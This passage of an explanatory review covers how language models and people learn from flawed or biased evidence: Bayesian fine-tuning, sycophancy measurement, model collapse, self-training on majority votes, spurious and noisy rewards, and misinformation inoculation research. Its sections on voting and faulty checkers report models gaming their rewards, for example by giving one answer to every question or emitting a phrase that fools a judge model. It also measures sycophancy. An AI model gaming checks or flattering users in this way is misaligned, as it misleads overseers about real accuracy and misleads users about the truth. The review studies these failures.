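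In another test, an exact calculation used each model's estimates to choose the flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant by only 2 percentage points for the model that the assistant had taught, but by 9 points for the one taught by the oracle. The assistant-taught model was already making nearly the best use of its estimates, so most of its remaining errors probably came from the estimates.

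Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach two skills, inferring the user's preferences and acting on them. The original Gemma also lacked the second skill, since its recommendations hardly improved even when Qiu and colleagues told it what the user probably preferred.

### Where the skill stops

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used a Bayesian teacher that also chooses which questions to ask. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three puzzles: working out hidden logic circuits, finding a film a user will like, and guessing a secret word. The share of circuit puzzles the model solved rose from 0% to 93%, and the average number of attempts at the secret word fell from 32 to 3.4.

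A model trained on two of the puzzles did no better than the original model on the third. The flight, hotel and shopping tasks all involve inferring preferences from choices between a few options, so Qiu and colleagues' models may have learned a procedure for that kind of problem rather than a general ability to revise beliefs.

Copying the teacher's beliefs as well as its actions often helped. When the training text included the teacher's current estimates before each action, the model found the user's favourite film in 34.5% of cases, compared with 8.5% without them. But models that copied the teacher's estimates solved more of the circuit puzzles when those estimates were approximate (93%) than when they were exact (84%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may not be reliable.

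The word puzzle shows a disadvantage of learning from a teacher that never loses track of the evidence. In about 2% of games, the model wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The teacher never makes this mistake, so its examples don't show how to recover from it. Ye and colleagues' mathematics solutions did include examples of recovery, because they contained wrong steps followed by corrections.

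### Evidence or flattery

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They compared the answers when the prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a named third person, or the same opinion from the user. If a model moved further towards the opinion when it came from the user than when it came from the third person, they counted the difference as sycophancy.

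All the models tested this way moved further for the user than for the third person. The method assumes that the user knows no more than the third person, which seems reasonable for these questions but wouldn't be if the user were describing their own symptoms.

Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the answers of its own that best fitted Bayes' rule. They didn't need to know the truth to choose these answers, because they applied the rule to the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 50%, and assigns a piece of evidence a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. After seeing the evidence, it should raise the claim's probability to 60%, so an answer of 90% would be inconsistent.

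Fine-tuning reduced the extra weight the model gave to a user's opinion over a third person's, partly by making it give more weight to other people's opinions. For a claim that starts at 50%, the extra shift for a user's opinion would have moved the original model to 76% and the fine-tuned model to 53%. A third person's opinion alone had almost no effect on the original model but would have moved the fine-tuned one to 66%.

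When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, the total effect of a user's opinion even increased after this training. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, reduced the total effect in both versions of the test. Neither method checks the model's beliefs against an outside source, so a model that starts out certain of a falsehood could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and remain wrong.

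### Does pretraining text contain too little unreliable evidence?

Kim and colleagues based their conjecture that training text contains too little unreliable evidence partly on tests that gave models explanations with faulty reasoning but the right answer. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average stated confidence fell only from 0.998 with a correct solution to 0.988 with one of these flawed solutions.

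They left the conjecture untested, and one of their results counts somewhat against it. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post or a private individual, so they must have learned something about reliability from their ordinary training. However, the more reputable source didn't always make their answers more accurate.

Fine-tuning can improve how models deal with unreliable evidence. *UniKnow* (2025) made models more reliable by training them on several kinds of context, including uninformative ones, and taking into account whether the model already knew the answer. This doesn't show that a gap in the pretraining text caused the original weakness, since fine-tuning could also correct a weakness that had another cause.

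Pretraining text probably contains plenty of unreliable claims, since the web is full of contradictions, but it may lack examples of people who receive an unreliable report, believe it to the right degree and later learn the truth. The flight experiments fit this idea, because Gemma learned very little from random errors and a lot from well-judged guesses.

To test this directly, researchers could pretrain otherwise identical models with and without such examples, then measure how much reports from reliable and unreliable sources change the models' confidence. Krestnikov and Joshi and colleagues trained models on text of mixed reliability, but they measured which answers the models favoured, not whether new evidence changed their confidence by the right amount.

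## What happens when a system learns from its own flawed output?

A system that trains on its own output usually becomes more consistent, whether or not its answers are right. It becomes more accurate if its most common answers were already correct, or if something outside the system checks its answers. With a reliable check, even wrong answers are useful for training.

### The loop

A self-learning system produces answers, usually several to each question. A selection rule keeps some of them or gives each one a score. Training then makes the kept or high-scoring answers more probable, and the updated model produces new answers for the next round.

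The selection rule determines whether any outside information enters the loop. An answer key, or a program that runs the model's code, can add information the model didn't have. A vote among the model's own answers adds no outside information, although it may still pick out the best of what the model already produces.

### Copies of copies

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues studied the loop without selecting among the outputs. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got worse over the generations, a decline they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

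Rare content disappears first. Suppose 1% of texts mention a certain illness, and each generation learns from 100 texts written by the previous one. The chance that the first 100 texts never mention the illness is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, later generations have nothing to learn it from. Larger samples delay the loss, but every generation adds new sampling errors to the ones it inherited.

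Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. In their version, the real data stays in the training set and each generation's output joins it. For a simple linear model, they could calculate the error after n generations. If e is the error from training once on real data, then

error when new data replaces old = n × e

error when data accumulates = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

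After ten generations, the error is 10e in the first case and 1.55e in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65e. Language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern, as did models of images and molecules. The second case shows tolerance of flawed output rather than a benefit from it, because the error is still larger than with real data alone. The later generations also train on a much bigger dataset, which takes more computation.

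### Letting the majority decide

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. If they have no answer key, they can use the model's most common answer to each question as the label. Zuo and colleagues (2025) did this in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers each question many times, and attempts that match the label earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.

Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the model's most common answer and shrinks the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. On the first of two questions, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 40% of the time.

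| | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, right answer | Question 2, favourite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| After one round | 57% | 21% | 57% |
| After two rounds | 73% | 14% | 73% |
| After three rounds | 84% | 8% | 84% |

Average accuracy rises from 35% to 46%, so a developer who watches only the average will see steady progress. But on the second question, the chance that ten attempts include at least one right answer falls from 97% to 56%. A low temperature had a similar effect on the chess models, but a user can turn the temperature up again, whereas training changes the weights.

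In practice, the model may do better than this example suggests, because what it learns from one question can help with another, which may change the next vote. Zuo and colleagues reported that their trained models beat the original models' majority answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites a case in which this kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems.

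They also cite a case where 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose ten attempts contain the right answer once, one wrong answer three times, and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer, so those three attempts are wrongly rewarded and the correct one is wrongly denied a reward, but the other six correctly get nothing. So 60% of the rewards are right although the label is wrong, and the share rises if the wrong answers are more scattered. A high share of correct rewards is less reassuring than it sounds, because every rewarded attempt in this example was wrong.

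### When voting breaks down

Shafayat and colleagues (2025) trained models for longer on their own majority answers. Accuracy rose at first, roughly as it did with real labels, and later collapsed. The models had learned to give the same final answer to every question. If a model answers "1" to everything, every vote is unanimous and every attempt earns the full reward.

Later work found the same breakdown. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the reward from majority voting rose sharply, then performance dropped. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44% to 2.4%. The training reward measures agreement among the model's answers, so it does not reveal a collapse in accuracy.

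Real models have shown a similar loss to that of the harder questions in the invented example. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training without outside labels lost 21.6% of the problems across three models and added only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

A small outside check can prevent much of this. When researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems, training no longer collapsed, as long as they chose the problems deliberately rather than at random. Another group accepted a majority answer only if a program could verify a formal proof of it. On average over nine tests, its three models did about as well as when they were trained on the real answers. One scored 35.40, compared with 35.56.

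### Making beliefs agree with one another

Voting makes a model's answers to the same question agree. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested whether self-training could also make answers to different questions consistent with each other. They treated the probability a model gives to a statement as the model's degree of belief in it.

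They trained 60 small models on texts in an artificial language that can express only the order of 200 items, such as "A comes before B". In each case, 15 simulated authors wrote the texts. Every author was perfectly consistent, but the authors disagreed with one another, and this was enough to make the models inconsistent. Suppose three authors rank three items as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
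|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | A | B | C |
| Author 2 | B | C | A |
| Author 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that follows the majority on each pair ends up with a circle. To measure such problems, Betz and Richardson required that

P(A before C) ≥ P(A before B) × P(B before C)

In some models, more than 15% of the cases tested broke this rule after the initial training.

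For self-training, a program gave each model prompts made from that model's strong beliefs, had it continue them, and kept the highest-scoring texts as training data. After up to 300 steps, the models broke the rule less often and their probabilities were more coherent in other ways. However, the training data also included 4 sentences from the original texts for every 10 that the model had written.

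Betz and Richardson then planted a statement that contradicted something all 15 authors had agreed on. The models came to assign it a probability close to 1. As self-training continued, the probabilities they assigned to related statements also shifted, roughly in the direction Bayes' rule requires. Models that trained on the planted statement without new self-generated text became badly inconsistent.

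The self-trained models therefore handled the new statement well, but nothing in the process tested whether it was true. Coherence can't establish truth, because reversing every ranking in the texts would produce beliefs that satisfy all the same rules. Self-training can remove a contradiction, like the circle above, but it gives no way to tell which of two consistent accounts is true. This is also why the coherent errors in Krestnikov's experiments were so hard to correct.

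### Learning from mistakes with a check

A model's mistakes become much more useful when something outside the loop identifies them. Ye and colleagues trained models on solutions in which a correction followed each wrong step. This raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to roughly 94%. But later light fine-tuning on the same kind of solutions did little for a model pretrained on error-free text.

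Setlur and colleagues (2024) used the model's own mistakes. The model attempted mathematics problems several times, and a program compared its final answers with the known ones. Training only on the successful attempts can reinforce irrelevant or faulty steps, because a solution containing them can still reach the right answer.

To use the failed attempts, they had to find out where each one went wrong. They let the model finish the problem many times from each point in the solution, then calculated

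value of a step = share of correct endings after the step − share of correct endings before it

Suppose the problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the model reaches the correct answer, 2x + 15, in 60% of attempts. If it first writes 6x + 15 − 4x, 90% of the continuations end correctly, so that step raises the success rate by 30 points. If it first writes 6x + 5 − 4x, only 5% do, so that step lowers the rate by 55 points. Training makes the first step more likely and the second less likely. When an error comes late in a solution, training doesn't make the good steps before it less likely just because the final answer was wrong.

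With this method, the model reached the accuracy that would otherwise have required about eight times as many problems with correct solutions. This gain from flawed data depends on the check, which first marks the final answers and then scores the continuations.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that replacing the check with random rewards doesn't always ruin the training. They used five kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4% on the MATH-500 set of competition problems.

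| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Nothing, the reward was random | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The majority labels in this experiment came from a single vote before training, so the model couldn't earn more by making later votes unanimous.

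Random rewards look nearly as good as rewards for correct answers in Qwen models, but Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage for Qwen too. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Even on MATH-500, the correct rewards did best, but the experiment still raises the question of how a reward without information can improve anything.

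### Three explanations

One explanation is that training brought out a skill the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it. These solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. With random rewards, the share containing code eventually rose to about 95%. If all solutions used code and were still right 61% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 12 points, roughly half the observed gain.

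A further test by Shao and colleagues supports this. When they made the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose 15 points to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only models that do it well.

That still leaves the question of why random rewards made code more common. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

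push = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

With random rewards, the average push on any answer, good or bad, is zero. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't rise to its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping can only stop it from falling. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.08 and 0.12. Over many random updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen was code.

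Without clipping, code and accuracy did not rise in the same way, but runs varied so much that some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that the bias from clipping was too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. It argues that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck.

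Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none from a set published after its release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards make a contaminated model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

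Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results on these problems, random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve them, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made them worse. They also found that much of the gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did far better without the official chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including this one, by comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardised results.

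Contamination can't be the full explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training and trained them further on newly generated arithmetic problems. They gave two of these versions exactly the same answers to learn from, with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from shortly after the start of a stage with more carefully selected, task-focused text. When the answers were written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

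Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. This supports the idea of a skill that is present but not yet reliable. But the paper's most striking figures, such as a rise from 13.5% to 80%, come from the best of 16 runs. With the same set of answers, the average gain was only 4.5 points. Finding the best run requires testing all of them on problems with known answers, so an outside check is still needed.

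These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably differs between models. The effect of a single sentence about Python is strong evidence that Qwen already had the skill. Contamination also makes Qwen's MATH-500 scores unreliable as a measure of learning. None of the experiments suggests that random rewards taught a model any mathematics.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checks are rarely random, but they are often imperfect. A program may reject "0.5" because the key says "1/2", and a language model acting as a judge may accept a confident wrong answer. Suppose these errors are random. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is then

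J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether a checker's errors only slow a model's learning or also change where it ends. The analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarise uses J, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It predicts slower learning when J is positive, none when J is zero, and collapse when J is negative. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7 and the model should learn about 70% as fast as it would with a perfect checker. If both error rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which noise shrinks the gap between rules in Angluin and Laird's theory.

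Experiments partly support this. In one reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The apparent tolerance of noise may therefore be partly due to Qwen's familiarity with the test problems.

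False answer keys are a harder case when the false answers are ones the model already tends to give. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used such labels. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss at 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points when all were wrong. Five newer versions of the training method did no better than ordinary GRPO. The researchers also found that 16.4% of the answers they had collected as wrong were right, so labels assumed to be false may include many true ones unless someone checks them.

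*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong ones but found less harm. In most settings, up to 30% wrong labels made little difference. Qwen tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50% on graph problems. The model and the subject seem to matter as much as the error rate.

The worst errors are those a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the reward came from a language model that certain opening phrases could fool, 94% of another model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A coherent error in the checker works like a coherent error in a dataset, except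 that the model produces more and more of the answers that exploit it.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, occasional access to a perfect checker helped only partly. When it was used on every tenth step, the model's progress was delayed instead of stalling for good, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept writing the phrase that triggered the faulty checker's errors.

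### People and AI in the same loop

A feedback loop can also run through people's decisions. Suppose the city with equal numbers of potholes in Hillside and Riverside sends its inspectors where the biased model predicts potholes, so that 80 of every 100 inspections take place in Hillside and 20 in Riverside. If inspectors find a pothole in half of their inspections in each district, the city records 40 new potholes in Hillside and 10 in Riverside. The new data seem to confirm the model's 4-to-1 ratio, but that ratio came from where the inspectors were sent. The city could detect the mistake by comparing the number of potholes found per inspection, which is the same in both districts.

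Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested such a loop with more than 1,400 people. Participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" 53% of the time, when 50% would have been correct. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers went from choosing "sad" about 50% of the time to 56%.

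The network's larger bias is to be expected. If 53 out of 100 people call an ambiguous set of faces sad, "sad" is the most probable answer, and a network that must give a single answer will say "sad" every time. The majority vote turned a small lead into near-certainty in the same way. Clear cases limit the effect, because the network and the people agree on them.

Bias didn't grow in this way when participants saw other people's answers. Participants also changed their minds more often when they disagreed with the AI than when they disagreed with another person. In a related task, people who worked with an accurate AI made more accurate judgements themselves, so the AI's influence can spread corrections as well as bias.

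## How do people learn from false and skewed experience?

People can become more careful after hearing falsehoods, but the clearest evidence comes from children who could already recognise the falsehoods and could easily check the next claim. Adults who practise on examples of misinformation believe less of it afterwards, though in several studies they also became less likely to believe true news. People tend to find a falsehood more believable when they hear it repeatedly without a correction.

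### Zebras and aliens

Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested an idea close to the HackerNoon essay's in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*. In their first study, 60 children aged four to six used a tablet to judge 12 statements about animals, each with an accurate picture of the animal. Half heard only true statements. For the other half, four of the 12 were blatantly false, such as a claim that zebras have red and green stripes.

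The next page showed 20 aliens called zorpies, all wearing dark glasses, with the claim that every zorpie had exactly three eyes. A child could tap an alien to remove its glasses, then accept the claim, reject it or check another alien. Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 aliens on average, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63. Much of this gap came from children who checked nearly all 20. The estimated increase for a typical child was only about one check, but the difference remained clear when the researchers capped the highest counts at eight.

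The second study involved 62 children aged four to seven, in five groups that heard 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% false statements. Each statement appeared as a separate search result, read in a different voice. Children who had heard more falsehoods checked more aliens, so they seemed to be judging the whole collection of sources instead of one unreliable speaker. The trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), with only 12 or 13 children in each group. Older children responded more strongly to the share of falsehoods, although age had made no difference in the first study.

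### What the children could already do

Children in the first study judged 8.43 of 10 statements correctly on average, even when some were false, because they knew about zebras or could look at the picture. In the essay's example, though, the child believes her parents when they tell her that 2 + 2 = 5. Orticio and colleagues expect that children probably wouldn't become more sceptical from falsehoods they can't detect.

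Checking was also unusually easy, since one tap revealed an alien's eyes and the evidence was never misleading. Every zorpie did have three eyes, so the additional checks didn't make anyone's answer more accurate. To find out whether they would have exposed a false claim, the researchers ran a simulation using the number of aliens each child had actually checked. If k of the 20 aliens are exceptions and a child checks n of them, then

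P(finding an exception) = 1 − (ways to choose n aliens from the 20 − k ordinary ones) / (ways to choose n aliens from all 20)

If two of the aliens are exceptions to the claim, a child who checks two aliens has a 19% chance of finding an exception, and a child who checks seven has a 59% chance. So the extra checks would help a lot, provided the child rejects the claim after finding an exception. No child faced a false claim about the aliens, so the experiments didn't measure how well children tell true claims from false ones.

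There is slight evidence that hearing false statements may also make children reject true ones. In the second study, four of the 24 children who had heard 60% or 80% false statements wrongly rejected the true claim, while none of the other 38 did. In the first study, two of the three children who rejected it had heard falsehoods. These numbers are too small to show that the exposure caused the rejections, and Orticio and colleagues stress that most children investigated the claim instead of dismissing it. But a larger study should look for this effect.

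The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and the people running them knew which group each child was in. The test came immediately after the animal statements. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who was not involved in the research, said in Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* that nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts or extends to other subjects.

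### Whom children believe

Children also use past errors to choose between sources. In a typical experiment, two people name familiar objects, and one keeps getting the names wrong. When the two then give different names for an unfamiliar object, preschoolers tend to believe the one who was right before. By age four, they can distinguish someone who is wrong 20% of the time from someone who is wrong 80%, and by six or seven they also consider how serious the errors are.

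Spotting an unreliable source seems to be harder in written text. In *Epistemic vigilance online*, Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020) gave 48 children aged eight to ten two printed webpages on each of three topics. One page in each pair contained three obvious errors, and the two pages disagreed about two facts the children didn't know. For example, one page listed ash as the wood used to make guitars, and the other listed spruce. The researchers counted how many of the two answers each child took from the accurate page, so guessing would give an average of 1. Afterwards they asked the children to find the errors.

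| Type of error | Answers taken from the accurate page (out of 2) | Errors found when asked (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, such as "familee" | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| False facts, such as polar bears with stripy fur | 1.10 | 2.54 |
| Exaggerations, such as snow every day in winter | 1.02 | 2.54 |

The children could find nearly all the errors when asked, but only the spelling mistakes clearly affected which page they trusted. Even the 30 children who identified the page with the false facts took, on average, only 1.17 of their two answers from the accurate page, which was not reliably better than guessing. Most children chose whichever answer sounded more plausible. The comparison between error types is uncertain because each type appeared with a different topic. The children also read aloud, which may have made misspellings more noticeable.

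The much younger children in Orticio and colleagues' study did respond to false facts, perhaps because they had to judge whether every statement was right or wrong. Einav and colleagues did not mention the errors until the end. If that explains the different results, exposing children to false statements may do little unless someone also asks them whether the statements are true. A study could test this by having some children judge the false statements and others only listen to them.

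Children can have trouble rejecting misleading claims even when they hear them face to face. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers saw evidence that contradicted what an adult had told them, but rarely looked for more and struggled to disregard the claim.

### Inoculation against misinformation

A 1979 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus suggested that blatant falsehoods also make adults more careful. After people received an obviously false account of an event they had seen, they were harder to mislead about subtler details. Orticio and colleagues report that recent attempts to replicate this result failed. They also cite studies in which adults who saw a largely false news feed became disproportionately likely to judge true headlines false.

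Psychologists have therefore mostly tried combining exposure with an explanation. William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. He studied beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as that it is good to brush one's teeth after every meal. He expected people to defend such a belief better if they had already seen a weak argument against it together with a refutation.

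Roozenbeek and van der Linden applied the theory to online misinformation in a browser game called Bad News, which over a million people have played. Instead of refuting particular claims, the game is meant to teach players how misinformation works by having them spread it. A player tries to gain followers and credibility, and earns badges for six techniques:

- discrediting opponents
- using emotional language
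- increasing polarisation between groups
- impersonating people through fake accounts
- spreading conspiracy theories
- trolling, or provoking outrage

In a typical trial, participants rate the reliability of some headlines from 1 to 7, play the game and then rate headlines again. Some trials include a control group that plays Tetris. People who play the game usually rate false headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that inoculation moderately reduced the credibility of misleading content in the short term (by 0.35 standard deviations). But people could be rating false headlines lower either because their judgement has improved or because they now doubt all headlines more.

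### Discernment and doubt

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. It assumes that each headline gives a reader an impression of being more or less true. True headlines give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader believes every headline whose impression is above a certain threshold. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the two standard measures as

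d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

c = −½ × [z(share of true headlines believed) + z(share of false headlines believed)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′, is the reader's discernment, the distance between their average impressions of true and false headlines. The second, c, is the position of the threshold, which rises as the reader becomes more doubtful. The table shows four invented readers.

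| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Difference | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.0 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 50% | 15% | 35 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Better informed | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.7 | 0 |

The first three readers are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones and differ only in their threshold for believing them. A trial that measured only belief in false headlines would rank the doubtful reader above the better-informed one. Subtracting belief in false headlines from belief in true ones can also mislead, because the difference rises from 22 to 40 points when the very trusting reader becomes neutral. Higham and colleagues (2024) warn that this can make an intervention appear to improve discernment when it has only changed how readily people believe things.

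General doubt can make people less accurate because most news they encounter is true. In a feed with 950 true headlines and 50 false ones, a neutral reader who becomes doubtful will believe about 8 fewer false headlines and 190 fewer true ones. Many people already lean toward doubt. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers with 194,438 participants found that people distinguish true from false news rather well, but in about two thirds of the comparisons they doubted true news more often than they believed false news.

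### Do the games improve discernment?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection methods to reanalyse existing trials of games meant to help people spot fake news. They concluded that the games mainly made people more likely to call any news false. Most of the data came from the games' proponents, who had reported the games as a success.

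New experiments supported this. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams repeated one of the original trials with 353 participants and more true tweets. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Playing Tetris had neither effect. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones than if it had one.

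Two trials seemed to show a clear improvement even with signal detection methods. According to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, the earlier trial used true headlines so familiar that nearly everybody already believed them. Belief in them had little room to change, so the method couldn't measure discernment properly.

The other trial, by Iyengar and colleagues, tested 1,002 people in India and found a moderate improvement. Everyone saw the same headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. They measured discernment as the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Discernment was 73% before the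 game and 72% after. The sample was large enough to detect an improvement of the size Iyengar and colleagues had found, but could easily have missed a very small one.

The proponents responded with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more doubtful overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says this moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he points out that all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If its experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, their errors would lean the same way, like those in consistently biased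 training data, and combining 33 experiments wouldn't cancel them out.

Another recent meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more doubtful without improving their discernment. Only paying people improved discernment without adding doubt. This suggests that people can probably judge headlines better than they usually do, like the children who found the errors on the webpages only when asked.

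The choice of experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Seabrooke and colleagues make this point about an earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which also found better discernment but covered other kinds of inoculation as well as games. In the trials that were also in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, Lu and colleagues too found mostly lower belief in real news. Many trials also used only two or three true headlines, which makes any measure of discernment unreliable. The independent evidence suggests that Bad News is more likely to make players doubt news in general than to improve their judgement. The question is still open for inoculation as a whole, and the most useful new evidence would come from large trials with many true headlines, run by other research groups.

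### How long the training lasts

The effect of inoculation against misinformation fades. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which it had disappeared after 48 hours unless participants took a test immediately after the training. Neuroscience News, drawing on a University of Oxford release, describes a newer study in which people who remembered the training better resisted misinformation for longer. Reminders that strengthened this memory extended the effect, whether the training was a text, a video or a game.

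Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises to the game Bad News to tell players whether their judgements were right. The game concentrates on spotting false news, so feedback on both true and false news might also teach players what true news looks like. In the experiment comparing the game with and without these exercises, discernment improved significantly only in the group with feedback, by 0.06 standard deviations. Seabrooke and colleagues call an effect of this size negligible.

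Practice with feedback has also failed to improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) assigned 282 people to practise on true and false headlines with feedback, to play the game Bad News or to do neither. The groups did not differ in this ability afterwards. Perhaps false headlines have too little in common for a short practice session to teach anything general. Seabrooke and colleagues had more success with similar practice in telling real photographs from AI-generated images, which may share more visual clues.

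### Falsehoods that stick

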